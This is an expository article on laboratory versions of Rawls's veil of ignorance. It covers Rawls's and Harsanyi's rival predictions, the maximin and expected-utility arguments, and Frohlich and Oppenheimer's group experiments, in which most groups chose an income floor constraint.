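# Veil-of-ignorance experiments as real runs of the original position

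## The original position as a procedure, and what a laboratory can copy

The original position is an imagined situation in which people agree on principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999) based his account of social justice on it in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. He called the restriction on what these people know the veil of ignorance. Behind it, they don't know whether they will be rich or poor, clever or slow, religious or not. Rawls intended the original position as a thought experiment, but since the 1980s researchers have also run it with real people, who choose a principle for dividing money behind an approximation of the veil and are then paid according to that principle.

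### Why Rawls wanted a veil

People who argue over how to divide the benefits of living together usually know what they stand to gain. Rawls gives the example of a man who knows he is wealthy and so finds it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust. If he knew he was poor, he would most likely propose the opposite. In *John Rawls and the "Veil of Ignorance"*, the philosopher Ben Davies says that if he were helping to design a society, he might be tempted to favour philosophers, men, or people who love science fiction novels.

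Letting people bargain from their actual positions does not help. Rawls discusses the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's example of two musicians who must divide their playing time. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather neither play. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, and on Braithwaite's analysis the fair split is twenty-six evenings for Matthew and seventeen for Luke. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, which seems to give him an advantage in making threats but not a just claim to more time.

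Rawls's remedy is a starting point where nobody knows which position they will occupy. Nobody can then tailor a principle to their own advantage or gain by holding out for better terms, because no one knows which terms would favor them. Whatever principles people would agree to under these fair conditions count as just, and the procedure contains no separate test for the right answer. Rawls does check the principles from outside the procedure, by comparing them with convictions he holds firmly, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Where they clash, he is willing to revise either the convictions or his description of the starting point. He calls the point at which all three fit together reflective equilibrium.

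### The parts of the procedure

The choosers, whom Rawls calls the parties, are equals, and each can propose principles and give reasons. In later writings he described them as trustees, each acting for one citizen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* uses the comparison to explain their motives. A trustee who sacrificed some of a client's interests to help someone else's client would be failing at the job. The parties likewise try to do as well as they can for themselves, or for those they represent, and make no sacrifices for one another. They also feel no envy, so none would accept a smaller share just to keep someone else from having a larger one. This does not make them selfish, because once the veil lifts they may find they have families, friends and causes for which they would give up a great deal.

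Since the parties do not know their own aims, it is unclear what they could want. Rawls answers that they want primary social goods, the social means that a person needs for almost any plan of life. These include basic rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that go with offices and positions, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The last are features of institutions, above all equal citizenship, that let people feel respected and think their aims worth pursuing. The parties assume that they prefer more of these goods to less. Someone may later discover that they have no use for more wealth, perhaps for religious reasons, but nobody will force them to take it.

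The parties do not know their class or status, their intelligence or strength, or their conception of the good (their values and plan of life). They do not know their own psychology, including whether they dislike taking risks. They also do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a thick veil and contrasts it with the thin one in the work of John Harsanyi, an economist who had described a similar choice in the 1950s. Harsanyi's chooser knows everything about people's desires and circumstances except which of those people he or she is.

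Rawls still lets the parties know any general fact that bears on the choice. They understand politics, the principles of economics and the laws of human psychology. They also know that their society has moderate scarcity, meaning there is enough for cooperation to be worthwhile but not enough to satisfy everybody's claims.

The parties choose from a short list of principles, which Rawls takes mostly from the history of moral philosophy. He admits that this is unsatisfactory, since the list may omit a better principle. His own two principles come first. One secures equal basic liberties for everyone. The other permits social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and if the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off, which is known as the difference principle. The main rivals are the classical principle of utility, which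 calls for the greatest total satisfaction, and the average principle, defended by Harsanyi, which calls for the highest average satisfaction. The list also includes mixed principles, which maximise the average subject to either a floor constraint, so that nobody falls below a stated minimum, or a range constraint, which caps the gap between the top and the bottom. Experimenters later adopted both constraints.

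Rawls excludes some principles from the list the parties choose from. To be included, a principle must contain no proper names, apply to everyone, be publicly known, rank conflicting claims, and be the final standard for settling them. "Everyone is to serve my interests" fails because "my" refers to a particular person. Rawls acknowledges that his argument holds only relative to the list, and that a different list would in general need a different argument.

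The original position involves surprisingly little discussion. The parties compare the principles in pairs until all of them agree that one is better than each of the others. Because they are equally rational and know of no differences among themselves, whatever convinces one of them convinces all, and Rawls says that we can view the agreement from the standpoint of one person selected at random. He imagines a referee who carries proposals back and forth and forbids coalitions, then remarks that the referee is superfluous. Unanimity, which real committees find hard to reach, is almost automatic. Rawls allows one exception to the rule that the parties cannot favour themselves. They know that they all belong to the same generation, so they could agree to save nothing for later ones, and he adds a further condition to prevent this.

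### Carrying it out with real people

Rawls and Harsanyi carried out the procedure only in thought. Rawls called the original position "purely hypothetical" and wrote that nothing resembling it need ever take place, although anyone can simulate the parties' reflections by reasoning under the same restrictions. He aimed for a "moral geometry", in which the choice of principles can be deduced from the description of the situation, but conceded that his own reasoning fell far short of this.

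Harsanyi and Rawls came to different conclusions, and the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer took this as a reason to turn from pure reasoning to experiments. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), they argue that the description of the original position does not settle what people in it would choose, so each theorist fills the gap with his own intuitions. They quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who complained that Rawls's parties are "replicas of Rawls himself" behind a veil. They also argue that a single thinker may be unable to foresee what a group of people with different lives and values would agree on after discussion.

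In an actual run of the procedure, real people make the choice. A philosopher can stipulate that the parties are free of envy, but an experimenter, who controls what participants learn and how their choices affect their pay, has to accept the motives they bring. The experimenter also has to observe the outcome instead of deriving it, and participants may choose something no theorist predicted or fail to agree at all. Whether such an outcome is evidence about the hypothetical choice is disputed.

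Every part of the procedure needs a stand-in. The usual ones are these, with details from the design of Frohlich and Oppenheimer:

| Part | In the original position | Usual laboratory stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Choosers | Free and equal persons, or their trustees | A few students, here five at a time |
| Motive | More primary social goods, without envy or sacrifice for others | More money, plus whatever other motives people bring |
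| Stakes | Life chances, one's own and one's descendants' | A few dollars |
| Veil | No knowledge of one's place, talents, values, attitude to risk, society or generation | A random draw of income class after the choice |
| General facts | The laws of economics, politics and psychology | A booklet of instructions, plus what participants already believe |
| Agenda | A list of whole conceptions of justice, liberties included | Four principles for dividing income, with freedom to add others |
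| Discussion | Unlimited reflection, which one person could do alone | A conversation, on average about twenty-five minutes |
| Agreement | Unanimity after comparison in pairs | Unanimity by secret ballot on pairs of principles; failing that, a payout at random |
| Afterwards | The principles hold in perpetuity | Payment, and in some designs a spell of work under the chosen principle |

Experiments copy some parts of the procedure closely. Voting on principles in pairs and the unanimity rule both come straight from Rawls. In one version of their instructions, Frohlich and Oppenheimer even kept the ban on proper names. Participants could not adopt a rule giving all the income to a named person, though they could adopt one giving it all to some unspecified person. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also asked participants to think of the dollar figures as yearly household incomes in a democratic society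 of moderate scarcity.

The stakes are the weakest part of the laboratory copy. When participants chose individually, Frohlich and Oppenheimer paid them one dollar for every $10,000 of income. In one sample society in their booklet, incomes range from $12,000 to $32,000 a year, so the payoffs for the poorest and richest households differ by two dollars. They told participants to expect much higher stakes in the group decision, and they varied the sums in some sessions, but they acknowledge that no laboratory can put participants' life chances at stake.

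The experiments also narrow the choice of principles. On Rawls's list, the mixed principles replace only the second of his two principles, so a society that adopts a floor constraint still guarantees equal basic liberties first. Participants in the experiments choose only among principles for distributing income. Their options leave out liberties, offices and self-respect, and replace average utility with average income. The experiments therefore test only the part of Rawls's theory about economic shares, where he thought our convictions were least secure.

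The laboratory veil is thinner even than Harsanyi's. Participants know their own tastes, politics and feelings about gambling, and lack only one important fact, which income class they will draw. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept this because they think ignorance of one's eventual position is enough to give everyone a reason to be fair to all. Experimenters also cannot supply the general facts that Rawls's parties are supposed to know, since, as the two point out, social scientists do not agree on the laws of economics and psychology. Students bring their own beliefs about, say, whether high taxes make people work less, and these beliefs may well affect what they choose.

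Discussion plays a larger role in the laboratory than in the original position. Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe Rawls as insisting on an extensive open discussion that lasts until the parties reach reflective equilibrium. This is hard to reconcile with his text, in which theorists and readers work towards reflective equilibrium, while the parties all reason alike and have no need to persuade each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the original position as a selection from a list rather than a wide-ranging debate. Five students around a table know that they differ, and any agreement they reach comes through discussion.

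The research began in political science. Frohlich and Oppenheimer, at first with Cheryl Eavey, ran groups in the United States and Canada and published their first results in 1987, and Polish colleagues repeated the experiment in Warsaw. Economists used the veil to study attitudes to risk and inequality, often dropping the discussion and having each person choose alone between distributions, which are lists of the payoffs for each position in a group. Psychologists turned it into a reasoning exercise in which people consider a dilemma as if they might be anyone affected by it. Experimental philosophers, who test philosophical claims by questioning ordinary people, also adopted it. Most recently, some artificial intelligence researchers have asked people behind a veil to choose a principle for an AI assistant, and others have replaced the participants with language models, the programs behind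 today's chatbots. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with language models and treats this as a task of translation. The model stands in for a person's background knowledge and experience, a written persona helps to make it a particular participant, and a free conversation may have to become a series of fixed turns.

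## What Rawls, Harsanyi and others predicted would be chosen

Rawls predicted that the parties would choose the difference principle, and Harsanyi predicted the average principle. A later game-theory model supports a floor constraint. In all three arguments, people want to do well for themselves and do not know who they will be. The arguments differ on whether such people can use probabilities and how much they would give up to avoid a bad outcome.

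### Rawls: choosing as if an enemy will assign your place

Rawls first reaches the difference principle without any theory of decisions under uncertainty. Nobody behind the veil can reasonably expect more than an equal share of the primary goods, and nobody has a reason to accept less, so the parties begin with equal division. They then see that some inequalities, such as higher pay that covers the cost of training, could make everyone better off than equality would. Since they feel no envy, they don't object to these inequalities. But those who benefit least have a kind of veto over any arrangement that leaves them worse off than equality. Whoever gains more must be able to justify it to those who gain least, and this leads to the difference principle.

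Rawls regards this reasoning as merely intuitive and looks for a stronger argument in maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. If *x*ᵢ(*d*) is what position *i* receives under distribution *d*, maximin selects the distribution that solves

$$\max_{d}\;\min_{i}\;x_i(d)$$

Under maximin, the chooser takes the distribution whose lowest figure is highest. Rawls illustrates the rule with three decisions, each with three possible results. The first leads to a loss of $700 or a gain of $800 or $1,200. The second leads to a loss of $800 or a gain of $700 or $1,400. The third leads to a gain of $500, $600 or $800, and the chooser takes it because even its worst result is a gain.

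A person designing a society would follow this rule if an enemy were going to assign them their place in it. Rawls finds this comparison helpful, though he does not want the parties to believe in such an enemy, since they should not reason from false premises. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, turns the comparison into a game in which one player, the Dæmon, constructs a world and an adversary, the Angel, then places the Dæmon in it. The Dæmon does best by making the worst position as good as possible. If the Angel has less power to do harm, the Dæmon can pursue a milder objective.

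Rawls agrees that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. He argues that it suits the original position because of three special features, which serve as the premises of his argument:

1. The parties have no usable probabilities. The veil hides their chances of landing in any particular position, and it hides so much about their society that they cannot even list the possible outcomes. They must also be able to justify the choice to their descendants, and Rawls thinks they could not do that with a guess about the odds.
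2. They care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves. Rawls argues that his two principles secure a satisfactory minimum, and that it includes basic liberties which the parties would not risk for more wealth.
3. The alternatives have outcomes that the parties could hardly accept. Some people have held that the principle of utility could justify slavery or serfdom if the benefits to others were large enough. Rawls leaves open whether it really could, because he thinks the possibility alone makes the gamble unwise.

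The last two premises hardly apply to an experiment with small payoffs. At worst, a participant earns very little, and most students would presumably prefer three dollars to one. So when Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat "maximise the floor income" as Rawls's prediction, they extend it to a situation where, on his own account, the case for maximin is much weaker.

Rawls also considers the objection that the difference principle seems to allow the better-off to gain a billion dollars if the worst-off gain a penny, but to forbid the same gain if the worst-off lose a penny. Maximin has a parallel difficulty. If one option pays either 0 or *n*, and another pays either 1/*n* or 1, maximin always selects the second, because 1/*n* is more than 0. This may be sensible when *n* is 2, but when *n* is a million, the chooser gives up a chance of a million to be sure of at least a millionth. Rawls replies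 that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract cases. He expects that in a competitive economy with equal liberties and fair opportunity, the higher incomes of the better-off would mostly cover training costs or meet the needs of organisations, and that extreme gaps would not last.

### Harsanyi: an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi published his version of the argument in 1953 and 1955, before Rawls's first paper on the subject. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) restates it and criticises Rawls. It gives the example of a man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be at best a minor official under socialism. For Harsanyi, this is only a personal preference, but the man would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems as though he had the same chance, 1/*n*, of taking the place of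 each of the *n* people in society.

The other premise is that a rational chooser maximises expected utility. That means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest sum. If *u*ᵢ(*d*) is the utility of person *i* under distribution *d*, the sum is

$$EU(d)=\frac{1}{n}u_1(d)+\frac{1}{n}u_2(d)+\dots+\frac{1}{n}u_n(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(d)$$

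This is also the society's average utility. Someone behind this veil who cares only about their own prospects will therefore choose the society with the highest average utility, as the average principle requires.

The chooser has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. To judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, Harsanyi says, he must ask whether they like fish, not whether he does. Harsanyi admits that people often make mistakes when they compare different people's utilities, but thinks they cannot avoid such comparisons. People make one, for example, when they wonder which friend would enjoy a present more.

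Rawls accepts that this reasoning leads to the average principle if the parties have no aversion to risk and treat every position as equally likely. He objects to using probabilities without evidence for them. Harsanyi replies that a chooser cannot avoid using them. Suppose someone offers you a choice of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you take the first, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning were at least one half, and if you take the second, as if it were at most one half. By the same reasoning, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, and Harsanyi sees no justification for such pessimism.

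Harsanyi's second reason for equal chances is moral and doesn't depend on the chooser's evidence. Equal chances express the principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals. Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, in which separate people's utilities go into a single sum. If Moehler is right, decision theory alone cannot show which of them described the choice correctly.

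### Why average utility is not average income

An extra $1,000 usually matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. A society can therefore raise its average utility by moving money from rich to poor, even if its average income falls a little. Such a transfer would be right under Harsanyi's principle but wrong under the principle of maximising average income.

Harsanyi infers how much an outcome matters to people from the risks they would take to get it, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised to measure utility. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, then by this method $1,000 has at least a thousand times as much utility for them as $5. Rawls objects that this measures attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answers that people accept such bad odds because they need the large sum badly and would hardly miss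 the small one, so the method does capture what matters to them.

The experiments offer participants "maximise the average income" as Harsanyi's principle, but his principle is to maximise average utility. The two coincide only for someone who is risk-neutral about money, meaning that they care about the average payoff and not about how widely payoffs vary. Harsanyi assumed risk neutrality only about utility, though Frohlich and Oppenheimer write that he assumed it without that limit. His chooser can be very cautious about money, so a group that turns down the highest average income may still be choosing in line with his theory.

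### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Harsanyi's main objection to maximin is that it makes a choice depend entirely on the worst possible outcome, even when that outcome is very unlikely. Anyone who followed it, he says, could never cross a street. He also imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago, which requires a flight the next day. Under maximin the person should stay, because the plane could crash and death is worse than a poor job. This holds however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job. Under expected utility, the person weighs the better job against the risk of dying. If the Chicago job has a utility of 100, the New York job 90 and death 0, the person should fly unless the chance of a crash is above one in ten.

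Harsanyi makes a similar case against the difference principle. A doctor has enough of an antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover completely, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. He says that the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the drug would do the other patient much more good. In another of his examples, the principle would require spending a surplus on training that barely helps a severely disabled person instead of on educating a gifted mathematician.

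Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for designing institutions and not for a doctor treating patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples are easy to scale up. A country, for instance, must decide whether its health budget should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill, and this decision affects hundreds of thousands of people.

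The flight example is a weak objection to Rawls, who never recommended maximin for everyday decisions in which people can estimate the odds. The medical example is a stronger one when it concerns a health budget, since how a country allocates care is plausibly part of the institutions Rawls wants to judge. Harsanyi also reverses the argument about descendants. He argues that someone who went without a life-saving drug because their ancestors had voted to give priority to the worst-off would have a legitimate complaint.

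Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but says this happens only when maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same ones. Rawls's own example with three decisions fits this claim, because the decision maximin selects also has the highest average if the three results are equally likely, about $633 against $433 for each of the others.

Even if maximin fails, that does not establish the average principle. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* concludes that the argument for maximin is not compelling, but that adding up utilities is only one of many ways in which morality might require us to combine people's interests.

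### Howe and Roemer: a floor for the moderately cautious

Howe and Roemer (1981), in *Rawlsian Justice as the Core of a Game*, model the choice behind the veil as a game and look for its core, the set of outcomes that no group of players could improve on for themselves by breaking away and acting together. According to Frohlich and Oppenheimer's summary, the principle people choose in the model depends on their risk aversion, which is how strongly they prefer a safer prospect to a riskier one with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. If they are moderately risk-averse, the core consists of an income floor, presumably funded by taxes, with no other limit on incomes.

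A floor appeals to such people because they want insurance against the worst positions but will give up only a limited amount of average income for it. Maximin would have them give up almost any amount to raise the minimum a little further.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also expected groups to choose a mixed principle, and when they first designed the experiments they informally guessed that groups would combine a floor with a range constraint. They expected a mixed principle partly because people differ in their attitudes to risk, and partly because they thought participants would care about people who cannot support themselves, about people's claims to what they earn, and about preserving the incentive to work. A group might thus adopt a floor as insurance for its members or as a compromise between need and entitlement, and researchers could not tell which from the vote alone. Later work therefore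 compared people's choices with their attitudes to risk.

### The predictions applied to four distributions

The sample problem in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's booklet has four distributions of yearly household income. Calculating their averages also requires the number of households in each income class. The chances in the table below are an assumption, taken from the booklet's illustration of a "fictitious" population. Participants did not learn the proportions when they made their paid choices. Because the classes differ in size, an equal chance of being any household gives these unequal chances of being in each class.

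| Income class | Assumed chance | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
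| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |
| Range | | $20,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 | $6,000 |

Maximising average income selects distribution 1, and maximin selects distribution 4. A floor constraint of $13,000 rules out distribution 1 and selects distribution 3, which has the highest average of the rest. Only a range constraint, such as one of $15,000, selects distribution 2.

Harsanyi's prediction depends on how utility rises with income. A common assumption in economics is constant relative risk aversion, under which a person feels the same about a gamble over a given percentage of their income whether they are rich or poor. The formula for the utility of an income *x* is

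$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}\quad\text{for } r\neq 1,\qquad u(x)=\ln x\quad\text{for } r=1$$

The coefficient *r* measures risk aversion. At *r* = 0, utility equals income, and the chooser is risk-neutral. Higher values can be illustrated with an even chance of $10,000 or $30,000, which is worth $20,000 on average. A person with *r* = 1 would exchange it for a guaranteed $17,320, and a person with *r* = 8 would accept about $11,040.

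The next table applies the formula to the four distributions, assuming for simplicity that every household has the same utility function. Each entry is the certain income that a chooser would find as good as a random place in that distribution.

| Coefficient *r* | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 | 1 |
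| 1 | $19,720 | $18,890 | $19,470 | $17,960 | 1 |
| 2 | $18,630 | $18,610 | $19,100 | $17,860 | 3 |
| 5 | $15,980 | $17,730 | $18,090 | $17,560 | 3 |
| 10 | $14,180 | $16,260 | $16,850 | $17,090 | 4 |

The best choice changes from distribution 1 to distribution 3 at a coefficient of about 1.35, and from distribution 3 to distribution 4 at about 8. Distribution 2 is never best. As the coefficient grows without limit, each entry approaches the lowest income in its distribution, so maximin is the extreme case of risk aversion.

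The second change comes so late because distribution 4 pays more than distribution 3 only in the lowest class, by $1,000. The two pay the same in the medium-low class, and distribution 4 pays less in every other class, by as much as $10,000 in the highest. To prefer distribution 4, a chooser must care a great deal about a one-in-ten chance of receiving an extra $1,000.

The exact thresholds depend on the assumed chances. If all five classes were equally likely, the thresholds would be about 0.6 and 6. Either way, the range between them is wide, and within it a person who follows Harsanyi's theory chooses distribution 3, just as someone who wants a floor of $13,000 does. An experimenter who saw only that choice could not tell whether the person was maximising expected utility or believed in a guaranteed minimum.

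### Rawls's case against mixed principles

Rawls considered mixed principles and rejected them. One of his major objections, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer report it, was that the parties could not agree where to set the limit. Unlike "maximise the average" or "maximise the floor", a floor constraint cannot be applied until someone sets a figure. In the example, a floor of $12,000 selects distribution 1, $14,000 selects distribution 3, and $15,000 selects distribution 4. People who all favour a floor may therefore want different distributions, from the one with the highest average to the one with the highest minimum. Behind Rawls's thick veil, the parties have very little to base a figure on.

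Rawls also doubted that a floor constraint was separate from the difference principle. Someone who keeps adjusting the minimum as conditions change must have some way of deciding the appropriate level, and may in practice be using the difference principle to do so. An observer who saw only the resulting policies might not be able to tell the two views apart.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think the floor constraint is usefully flexible because people have to choose the figure. They point out that a floor of $10,000 a year would be ludicrous in a medieval village, so a fair minimum has to depend on what a society can provide. They also think Rawls overlooked how discussion can help people agree on a figure. Real people know their own values and roughly what it costs to live, so they can propose figures and compromise. The groups in the experiments generally did agree on a figure, although it varied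 widely between groups.

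## The group experiments of Frohlich and Oppenheimer

Most groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments chose a floor constraint. Only one group chose to maximise the floor income, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer had treated as Rawls's prediction. They and their colleagues ran 98 sessions with students at the University of Manitoba in Canada, the University of Maryland and Florida State University in the United States, and Warsaw University in Poland. In 88 sessions, they asked a group to choose a principle. In the other ten, they imposed a principle without discussion, for comparison.

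### What happened in a session

The experimenters recruited five students at a time from university classes, avoiding people who knew each other well. Each student sat at a separate desk with a booklet. On the first page, they read that lifetime incomes depend partly on "genetic and social accidents" and that societies can deal with the resulting inequities and risks by redistributing income. Rawls held much the same view. Participants therefore read a reason to favour redistribution before they read any of the principles.

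The booklet then set out the four principles: maximising the floor, maximising the average, the floor constraint and the range constraint. Participants ranked them and rated, on a five-point scale, how sure they were of their ranking. They did this three more times during the session so that the experimenters could track whether they changed their minds.

After working through a sample problem, participants had to pass a comprehension test before they could continue. They had to find the floor and range of each of four new distributions and say which one each principle would select. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey say in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), one of the first reports on the experiments, that participants often failed at the first attempt but seldom after that, and that the experimenters helped anyone who was stuck. Participants then ranked the principles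 again.

Next, they made four choices on their own, for money. In each one they saw four distributions of yearly income and the average of each. They chose a principle, which selected one of the distributions, and drew a slip of paper from a bag to learn their income class. The experimenters paid them $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also listed what a member of that class would have received under the other principles. A slip for the lowest class in the first situation had these figures:

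| Principle | Income | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the floor | $13,000 | $1.30 |
| Maximise the average | $6,000 | $0.60 |
| Floor constraint of $12,000 | $12,000 | $1.20 |
| Floor constraint of $10,000 | $10,000 | $1.00 |
| Range constraint of $25,000 | $6,000 | $0.60 |
| Range constraint of $16,000 | $12,000 | $1.20 |

Someone who had chosen to maximise the average earned 60 cents with this slip and could see that maximising the floor would have paid $1.30. With a slip for the medium-low class, the same choice paid $2.70, and maximising the floor would have paid $1.60. Participants kept their slips. From the later discussions, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey judged that the draws taught people a good deal about the principles. But a run of bad luck could also have made someone more cautious, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit they cannot be sure what participants learned.

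After a third ranking, the five students met to choose one principle for the whole group. Each student could now earn as much as $40. The experimenters had prepared a large set of payoff distributions, which the group could not see. If the group agreed on a principle, the experimenters would pick a distribution that fitted it and randomly assign each member one of its five payoffs.

The group had to talk for at least five minutes and could continue, within reason, for as long as any member wanted. All five had to agree to end the discussion, first aloud and then by secret ballot. They then voted secretly on the principles two at a time, and adopted one only if it won unanimously against each of the others. If no principle did, they could return to the discussion and vote again. If they gave up or ran out of time, the experimenters picked a distribution at random from the whole set and paid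 the members according to it.

The penalty for failing to agree was mild. The group lost control over the kind of distribution it got, but its members still received money. The experimenters also forbade participants to share their earnings afterwards. Without this rule, five people could have agreed to split the money equally. They would then have had no reason to protect anyone from a low payoff, and the best principle for all of them would have been to maximise the average.

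The session ended with a questionnaire and a final ranking. A typical session lasted between one and two hours.

### What the groups chose

The experimenters required unanimity from 83 groups, and 76 of them agreed on a principle. The seven that failed to agree were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters cut the discussion short. Five more groups decided by majority rule, making 81 choices in total.

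Of these 81 groups, 63 (78 per cent) chose a floor constraint, ten chose to maximise the average income, and one chose to maximise the floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's tally by type of experiment shows that the other seven chose a range constraint.

The floor constraint was the most popular choice at every site. Thirty-one groups chose it in Maryland, 13 in Manitoba, 10 in Florida and 9 in Warsaw. Two other Warsaw groups chose a range constraint and one maximised the average. Judging by the number of participants, there were 20 Warsaw groups, so the one group that maximised the floor was probably Polish too. If so, none of the 68 North American groups chose to maximise the floor.

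Frohlich and Oppenheimer emphasise the political contrast between the sites. At the time, Manitoba had a socialist government, Poland had a communist one, and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. But the participants were all students. The researchers acknowledge that students may not expect to end up at the bottom of society, and that groups of welfare recipients or low-paid workers might choose differently. When participants first read the four principles, 57 per cent already ranked the floor constraint first, so its popularity did not originate in the group discussions.

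The category of floor constraints is broad. Three of the 63 groups combined a floor with a range constraint, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer had originally guessed groups would. Others may have come close to maximising the floor. When a group asked for a higher floor than any available distribution offered, the experimenters gave it the distribution with the highest floor, as if it had chosen to maximise the floor. One participant noticed the overlap and warned that setting the floor too high was "kind of like doing number 1", meaning the first principle in the booklet.

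In three of the four paid situations in the standard booklet, a floor of $13,000 was enough to select the distribution with the highest floor, and 19 of the 61 groups that named a dollar figure asked for at least that much. These groups did not know which distributions the experimenters would use, so it is unclear how many wanted the highest available floor. Still, the count of one group in 81 probably understates how much weight some groups gave to the worst-off.

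The ten groups that maximised average income are also a poor measure of support for Harsanyi, since his principle concerns average utility.

### The reasons participants gave

In the excerpts that Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote from the 349 pages of discussion transcripts, participants who favoured a floor mostly appealed to need. One wanted everyone to have "the basic things" and feared that a low floor would leave many people starving and homeless. Another thought that very poor people stay poor because they can't get enough food or an education, and that a guaranteed minimum would give them a chance to escape. Some arguments were more about how a floor would affect everybody else. One participant said that without a floor there would probably be a lot of crime, and that everyone would pay for it through insurance and health costs.

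Other participants worried about taking money from people who had earned it. One argued that those who study more and contribute more should have higher incomes, and said, "Welfare is not justice." When someone replied that a civilised society should be able to carry at least 10 per cent of its people, the first participant still accepted support for 2 per cent, to cover widows, orphans and people physically or mentally unable to take care of themselves.

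Participants also worried that a high floor would discourage work. One was at first attracted to maximising the floor, but then asked, "why should I work?" This participant thought that people living in poverty would want to maximise the floor, while guests at a hotel a few miles away in the resort of Ocean City would want something else. Maximising the average would give everybody an incentive but no protection, so the participant chose a floor constraint.

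In the sessions without paid work, a random draw settled everyone's pay, so an income floor could not make anyone lazier. Participants' arguments about incentives therefore make sense only if they had a real society in mind. According to Frohlich and Oppenheimer, most groups discussed the payoffs as yearly incomes in a society, and one participant described the group as "a little model of the whole economy". But many groups moved back and forth between that and the money they would take home, and a few talked mainly about the money.

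Some participants reasoned more like gamblers or buyers of insurance. One liked the floor constraint because "you're not going to walk away empty". Another suggested the widest possible range of payoffs, so that at least somebody would do really well, and a group member replied, "You're feeling lucky in other words." Range constraints attracted little support because they limited what anyone could win, and one participant objected that such a constraint was "going to keep us low".

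Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that the floor constraint won because it let groups balance need, entitlement and incentives. The excerpts fit this explanation, but they are a selection, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer do not report how often each argument came up. *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* reports a very similar task given to 94 American groups of five, with a count of the words people used. Of the 470 participants, 65 per cent mentioned the poor or a related term, 63 per cent mentioned salaries, and 43 per cent mentioned taxes. Need and earnings were both common topics, although a word count can't show which side a speaker took.

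One group went along with a participant who favoured maximising the average rather than setting a floor. The participant insisted on judging the matter "as if I'm some kind of god", looking down on society and asking what was best for it, but admitted that a range constraint would be better for an individual looking after themselves. One member of the group, however, remarked, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom."

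Frohlich and Oppenheimer use this group as an example of a discussion that may have gone down the "wrong" path. Yet they also describe the judgement of an ideal impartial observer as a traditional way of deciding what is fair, and this participant was attempting something like it. Treating the result as a distortion assumes that impartial people ought to choose a floor, which the experiments were supposed to test.

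Another group, whose members were about to work for their money, chose a range constraint of zero, meaning equal shares for all. They argued that none of them had been able to prepare for the task, that they were all spending the same time in the room, and that five people could trust each other to make an effort. One member said they would never agree to this in a society of fifty million.

### Larger spreads, losses and neutral wording

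To answer the objection that the stakes were too small, the experimenters tried two ways of making them feel higher. In some sessions, they lowered the lowest incomes and raised the highest in the distributions used for the four individual choices. In others, they gave each participant a $40 credit before the group discussion and wrote it on the participant's payoff sheet. The group then chose a principle for distributing deductions from these credits. Participants could end up with the same amounts as in a standard session but would think of the payoffs as losses. Some groups faced both changes.

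Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected both changes to draw attention to the floor and so make groups more likely to maximise it. They based their prediction about losses on the finding of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people respond more strongly to losses than to gains.

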